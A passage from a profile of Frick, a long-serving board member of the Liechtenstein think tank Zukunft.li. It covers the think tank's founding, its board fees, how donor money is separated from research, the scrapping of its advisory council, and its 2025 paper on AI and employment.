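Five people from Liechtenstein founded the think tank on 22 October 2014 to study the country's economic and social questions, and planned to start work in summer 2015, according to Zukunft.li (2014). Any two board members together could represent the foundation. Frick was on the first board and was still a member eleven years later. The role is a small commitment compared with her old job. The board met three times in 2025, and she received the standard flat fee of 3,000 Swiss francs.

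The foundation keeps its donors further from its research than the GDI keeps the clients of its commissioned studies. Private donors, several of them connected with the Hilti family, pay into a separate supporting foundation, which passed on 650,000 francs in 2025. Gerhard Schwarz, the board's president until March 2026, wrote in the annual report that the donors knew their money would be wasted if they tried to influence the work, because the think tank would lose its credibility. Schwarz was an insider, but the arrangement at least means that no paying client helps to formulate the question.

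Frick also sits on the board of directors of Ritter Schumacher Architekten, an architecture firm, according to a profile elipsLife published in November 2024.

During 2025 the board of Zukunft.li abolished its academic advisory council and took over the council's tasks. Each study now has one board member who looks after it as its "Projektgötti", or project godparent. Frick has a seat on the board, but the December 2025 paper on AI and jobs names only Goop, Hosp and Lorenz as authors. They put their hopes in a flexible labour market and workers willing to learn new skills, while Frick in 2024 was concerned about a social system that leaves people without an income when their work disappears.
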